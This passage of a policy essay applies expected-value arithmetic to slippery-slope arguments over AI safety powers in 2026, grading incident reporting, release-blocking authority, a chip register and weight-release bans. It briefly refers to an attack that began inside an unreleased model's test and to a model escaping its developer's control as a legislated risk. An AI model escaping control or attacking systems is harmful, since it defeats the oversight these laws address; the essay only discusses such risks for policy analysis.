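Suppose the harm is 20, and the chance of B is 6% with the power and 3% without it. Granting the power then adds 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 in expected harm. That is more than 0.4, so she should refuse. But if refusing would raise the chance of B to 5%, perhaps because a frightened legislature would overreact to a later disaster, granting the power adds only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so she should grant it. If B's harm were 80, she should refuse in both cases, since even one percentage point would add 0.8.

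The answer depends just as much on how well the power works. If it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, its benefit would only offset its drawbacks, and any slope at all would be a reason to refuse. If it lowered the chance by 1 percentage point, she could accept an added probability of sliding down the slope of up to 4.5%. Many disputes that seem to be about slippery slopes are probably about whether the first step would do any good.

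The probabilities must cover the same period, so she can't weigh ten years of benefits against a century of possible abuse. If she fears several outcomes, she should add up their expected harms. She should subtract any good that B would do, since compute permits might prevent some disasters even if they were a bad idea overall.

Some people will object to weighing liberty against lives at all. They can assign B a very large harm, but they still need to estimate how much a register would raise the probability of B, because a legislator who votes for one is only changing the odds that somebody else will harass people.

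### Motive and means

The added probability is the hardest number to estimate. It helps to ask separately whether an official will want to bring about B and whether he will be able to. If *w* is the chance that he wants to, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are his chances of succeeding with and without the register, then

$$\text{added probability of B}=w\,(a_1-a_0).$$

The 6% and 3% in the example come from multiplying a 30% chance that he wants to by a 20% chance of success with the register and a 10% chance without it. The formula assumes that the register doesn't change what officials want. But if people come to see permits as normal once a register exists, *w* rises too.

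This makes it easier to interpret the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, which pushes the engineer's estimate in both directions. She could take it as proof that officials are willing to punish a developer, which raises *w*. If *w* were 60%, the register would add six points instead of three. But officials used existing laws, which raises *a*₀ too. If they already had an 18% chance of success without a register, and *w* were still 30%, the register would add only 0.6 points, and she should support it. Evidence that officials wanted to do something but couldn't, because they didn't know who owned the chips, would help her most.

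| What to find out | Would raise the added probability | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | The register contains names that officials could not easily get otherwise | Nobody can say what the register would make easier |
| Who would act | An official has both a reason to misuse the register and access to it | The people who want B have no access and few votes |
| The base rate | Similar registers led to permits more often than having no register did | Permits were just as common without a register |
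| Past conduct | Officials misused similar lists and stopped only where the lists ran out | Officials left such lists alone for years, and outsiders were able to check |
| Existing law | B needs something that only the register supplies | Officials can already do B |
| Repeal | The data, staff or court rulings would outlast the register | The register expires by default and the agency deletes its records |

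The natural starting point is the base rate, meaning how often limited measures have led to stronger ones, but other fields offer too few cases to estimate it precisely. A register of dangerous pathogens became a permit system in six years, while gun registers led to confiscation after decades or not at all. Someone assessing a slippery-slope argument should start with a wide range and narrow it using the facts about the particular statute.

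Someone who can name the mechanism behind a slippery slope knows what to look for. Whitman and Rizzo's *Paternalist Slopes* gives the example of smoking bans. The first bans covered aeroplanes and workplaces, enclosed spaces where non-smokers could avoid the smoke only by giving up flying or changing jobs. Later bans covered restaurants, which people can avoid more easily. Some Californian towns then banned smoking on beaches and pavements, which aren't enclosed. Many people like the result, but less of the original reason applied at each step. Someone watching a chip register could apply the same test. If the agency starts listing clusters far too small to train a frontier model, the safety reason no longer explains what it is doing.

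Whitman and Rizzo also borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between a line that people can defend with a good argument and a line that holds in practice. The engineer needs evidence that a line will hold. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is arbitrary, but it has held since 1990, and that record is more useful to her than a clever argument for drawing the line somewhere else.

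### Whether the first step would work

Supporters of a power have to show that it would affect the danger they describe. A simple test is whether the power would have covered the incident that prompted the proposal.

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

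So the bill doesn't seem to cover the attack. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would leave out a new model in its first months on sale. The bill could still prevent other disasters, but its supporters can't use the Hugging Face attack to show how large *N* is.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is poor, the result often depends on who has the burden of proof. Volokh thinks an advocacy group that strongly opposes an outcome B may reasonably presume that even a small step A towards it is bad. The presumption no longer holds if A is very good on its own or highly unlikely to lead to B. He defends the presumption mainly as a shortcut for voters, most of whom have no time to study every bill and need a simple rule that is usually right.

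Those two exceptions match a large *N* and a small added probability, so the presumption is a rough version of the decision rule. It has no exception for cases where refusing A makes B more likely, though Volokh recognises elsewhere that this can happen. The presumption is a sensible shortcut for a voter with little time, but its use is much harder to justify for a congressional committee with staff and months of hearings.

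Volokh also defends a cruder shortcut, which is to oppose even modest proposals from people who want something more radical. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. By Volokh's shortcut, the engineer should oppose an incident-reporting bill if Sanders and Casar campaign for it. But their proposed ban was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and an incident report would do little to move it out of committee.

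Rizzo and Whitman identify conditions that make a slope likely instead of assigning a burden of proof. They expect more slipping when decision-makers disagree about the reasons for a rule, when its terms are vague, and when the ideas behind it are still developing quickly. AI safety meets all three conditions. They also expect it when a rule is clear on paper but nobody has the information needed to apply it. A law against any model with more than a 1% chance of killing 50 people would have this problem. Officials couldn't measure the 1%, so they would probably compare each model with the last one they had judged, and the standard could drift even though its wording never changed. A rule based on the number of chips avoids this problem because officials can count them.

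This is a better guide to the evidence than a presumption, but it doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking. Whitman and Rizzo accept that large enough benefits can justify risking a slippery slope.

The precautionary principle tries to assign the burden of proof. One version from 1998, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, places it on the proponent of an activity rather than the public. If the activity is training a frontier model, the developer must show that the model is safe. If the activity is building a register of everyone who owns powerful chips, the government must show that officials won't abuse it. The principle can therefore support either side, depending on which activity someone looks at first. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues more generally in *Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on every side of a decision, so a policy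 of avoiding them all would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all."

Sunstein accepts precaution in some cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives reasons for taking special care against worst cases, one of which is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. This is a good argument for AI safety powers and an equally good one for safeguards against their abuse, since a minister who creates a register gets the credit at once, while the abuse may happen under a successor.

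It seems fairer to divide the burden of proof according to who can get the evidence. Supporters of a power should show what harm it would prevent and how, because they chose its design. The engineer should name a mechanism and someone who would use it. The government should then disclose how it plans to use the data and who will have access, because she can't find this out herself. Supporters should provide stronger evidence for powers that would be harder to undo.

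### When both harms are permanent

Some people fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and others fear that a government will use its control of AI to stay in power forever. Nobody could reverse either outcome, and the probabilities are mostly guesses. Avoiding the worst possible outcome is a poor guide to which powers to grant. If extinction is worse than tyranny, anyone following that rule would have to approve any power that reduced the risk of extinction by even a tiny amount, however likely it made tyranny. People also can't apply the rule if they disagree about whether a power would raise or lower the risk of extinction.

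Comparing the two changes in probability is more useful, because it doesn't require knowing how likely either disaster is. Suppose the engineer thinks permanent tyranny would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe. If we ignore the power's running costs, she should refuse it only if it adds more than two percentage points to the chance of tyranny for every point it takes off the chance of catastrophe. She might be able to judge that ratio even if she has no idea whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

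She should also check which B is permanent. A later legislature could abolish compute permits, so they aren't as bad as permanent tyranny, even if they make it slightly more likely. Say permits do 20 units of harm and have a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a tyranny that does 200. That chance adds four units, so she should count the harm of permits as 24. People who want AI safety powers can make the same mistake by treating every hacking incident as if it were almost as bad as extinction.

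If the estimates are very uncertain, she can try the lowest and highest plausible values. Suppose the net benefit is between 0.1 and 0.9, the added probability is between half a percentage point and four percentage points, and the harm of B is 20. The expected harm is then between 0.1 and 0.8, so the rule could lead her to grant the power or refuse it. Averaging the guesses would produce an answer, but a small change in any of them might reverse it. She would do better to look for a version of the power whose risks are easier to judge.

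Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they pay for an "option", a measure that keeps open the chance to prevent the harm later. He warns that every choice may risk irreversible harm. Refusing a power also preserves an option, because the legislature can still grant the power next year, unless the catastrophe happens first.

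A temporary grant can be worth making even when a permanent one is not. Suppose the engineer thinks the register is equally likely to add nothing to the probability of B or to add six percentage points. The average is three points, so in the earlier example she should refuse. But suppose that if the register does raise the probability, she would see signs of trouble during a trial period, before B happened. The legislature could then keep the register if there were no signs, for a gain of 0.4, and end it if there were, for a result of about zero. The trial is worth 0.2 on average, which is better than refusing.

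This depends on the legislature acting on the bad signs. If it doesn't, the result is 0.4 − 0.06 × 20 = −0.8. With *r* as the chance that it ends a harmful register, the trial is worth

$$0.5\times 0.4-0.5\,(1-r)\times 0.8,$$

which is positive only if *r* is above 50%. A register that continues until someone repeals it might not pass that test. One that expires unless both houses vote to renew it has a better chance, because then doing nothing ends it.

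### The slippery-slope inefficiency

A legislature can reject a good law because too many members fear what it will lead to. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* calls this the slippery-slope inefficiency. Suppose 65 members of a 100-member chamber think a chip register is a good idea. Of these, 35 would also accept permits, but the other 30 fear that the register will lead to permits, so they vote no. The register fails with 35 votes, although nearly two-thirds of the members wanted it.

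Volokh's main remedy is a firm limit on B. If a constitution protects the right to own a gun, voters who like registration but fear confiscation can support registration. He thinks constitutional rights can thus help pass moderate laws as well as block extreme ones. In the chip example, a limit that reassured 20 of the 30 worried members would give the register 55 votes. Members who want permits might dislike the limit, but they would at least get the register.

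An imperfect limit can be enough to justify granting the power. In the worked example, the power added three percentage points to the chance of B and the break-even increase was two, so the limit would have to remove slightly more than a third of the added probability. If B's harm were 80, it would have to remove more than five-sixths. People who fear compute permits can therefore accept a weaker safeguard than people who fear tyranny.

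Limits can also reduce the benefit, because slowing officials down may let some harm through. If a limit lowered the benefit from 0.5 to 0.35, the net benefit would fall to 0.25. A limit that left one added point of risk would still be worth having when B's harm is 20, since that point adds 0.2 in expected harm.

An ordinary statute can't bind a later legislature, so how firm a limit is depends on who would have to agree to remove it. Rizzo and Whitman use the voting age as an example. Eighteen is arbitrary, but American legislators can't raise it a month at a time, because it is in the Constitution. The protection is weaker when the text is vague, since officials can then claim to be interpreting the limit instead of changing it.

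Rizzo and Whitman also see an advantage in rules that allow exceptions. A strict rule produces hard cases, and each one is an argument for changing the rule. The law could exempt any cluster of fewer than 10,000 chips unless the agency proves to a judge that a particular one is dangerous. The agency could then deal with an unusual case without asking for a lower threshold. But if judges treated each exception as a precedent, the threshold would fall anyway.

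Volokh suggests two other remedies. Courts can tolerate unequal treatment, so that legislators can pass a limited law without worrying that a judge will extend it. A bill can also give something to each side, which keeps either from looking unstoppable. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to combine a power to block models with a clause overriding state AI laws. That could satisfy developers who dislike state laws, but it doesn't help the engineer, who is worried about federal officials. A trade that suited her would have to take some power away from those officials.

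Firm limits can also start slippery slopes. Volokh warns that a constitutional right may change attitudes and lead judges to protect it ever more broadly. If a court ruled out permits by recognising a right to compute, a later court might use that right to strike down the register as well.

### Grading four powers

These grades are judgements based on the evidence up to December 2026, and they depend heavily on how a legislature writes each power.

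| Power | Evidence that it would help | What it adds to the chance of B | How easily a legislature could undo it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Good, if it covers near misses and internal tests | Little | Easily | Grant |
| Authority to block release | Moderate | Little or nothing if a judge must agree, much more if officials decide alone | Fairly easily, though court rulings would remain | Grant a narrow version |
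| Chip register | Weak so far | A moderate amount, mostly for small owners | Fairly easily, if the agency deletes its records | Refuse for now |
| Ban on releasing weights | Weak while other countries keep publishing | Potentially a lot, through enforcement | With difficulty, once officials monitor users | Refuse a general ban |

Incident reporting has the strongest case because it could have revealed the problems at OpenAI weeks before the attack, and reports give officials little they can use to control who may compute. But a report on an unreleased model could help someone put pressure on its developer, so the law should forbid officials to use reports for anything except safety.

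The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. The Kill Switch Act would require reports within 15 days but exclude incidents during structured testing, which produced the clearest warnings of 2026. A federal law with a poor definition would do more damage if it also stopped states from writing a better one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred new state rules on incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping more protective state laws.

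The proposals in Congress for authority to block a release differ so much that giving them a single grade would be misleading. The narrowest is a draft that Anthropic has circulated privately. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

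That last clause could mean that the law makes B less likely. If the draft ruled out letters like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June, developers would be safer from arbitrary orders with the law than without it, and the engineer should support it even if it prevented very few disasters. But the draft comes from a company that the law would regulate, so legislators should check whether the standard is so demanding that no judge would find it met. Officials would also find it hard to prove a risk of that size, so the rule could be clear but impossible to apply. And the clause might not prevent the government from labelling a company a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon did.

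The Kill Switch Act gives officials more freedom. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. Requiring a judge to approve the order, at least within a few days, would make the Act much safer. The Sanders and Casar bill would require government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models. Someone who fears permits can oppose that bill without a slippery-slope argument, because it already requires them.

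The chip register gets a poor grade mainly because its benefit is uncertain. None of the incidents of 2026 involved a developer unknown to the government. With *N* close to zero, even a small added probability justifies refusing the register. The grade should change if investigators find a dangerous training run on hidden chips, or if the United States and China agree to limit training and need a way to check each other.

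Congress may create a register for a different reason, to enforce export controls on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members take their seats. A list of chip buyers would help officials catch smugglers, but that is a reason to track exported chips, not a university's cluster in Ohio. Whitman and Rizzo warn that when a law has two justifications, people may later remember only one. If Congress justified a register by both smuggling and catastrophic risk, a later government could cite whichever reason was broader to extend it.

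The case for banning the release of weights is stronger in one respect, because nobody can recall a published model, whereas a developer made to wait six months can still publish afterwards. On Sunstein's account, this is a good reason to keep the choice open by delaying a particular model's release while experts test whether it could help someone make a pathogen. It is a much weaker reason to permanently ban a whole class of models, most of which may be harmless. A general ban would also leave Chinese models available and create the demand for monitoring that the engineer fears most.

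A narrow power to block releases could already cover the dangerous case, since publishing weights is one way to release a model. A separate ban on publishing weights should get credit only for the additional harm it would prevent, but it would bring all of its own enforcement problems.
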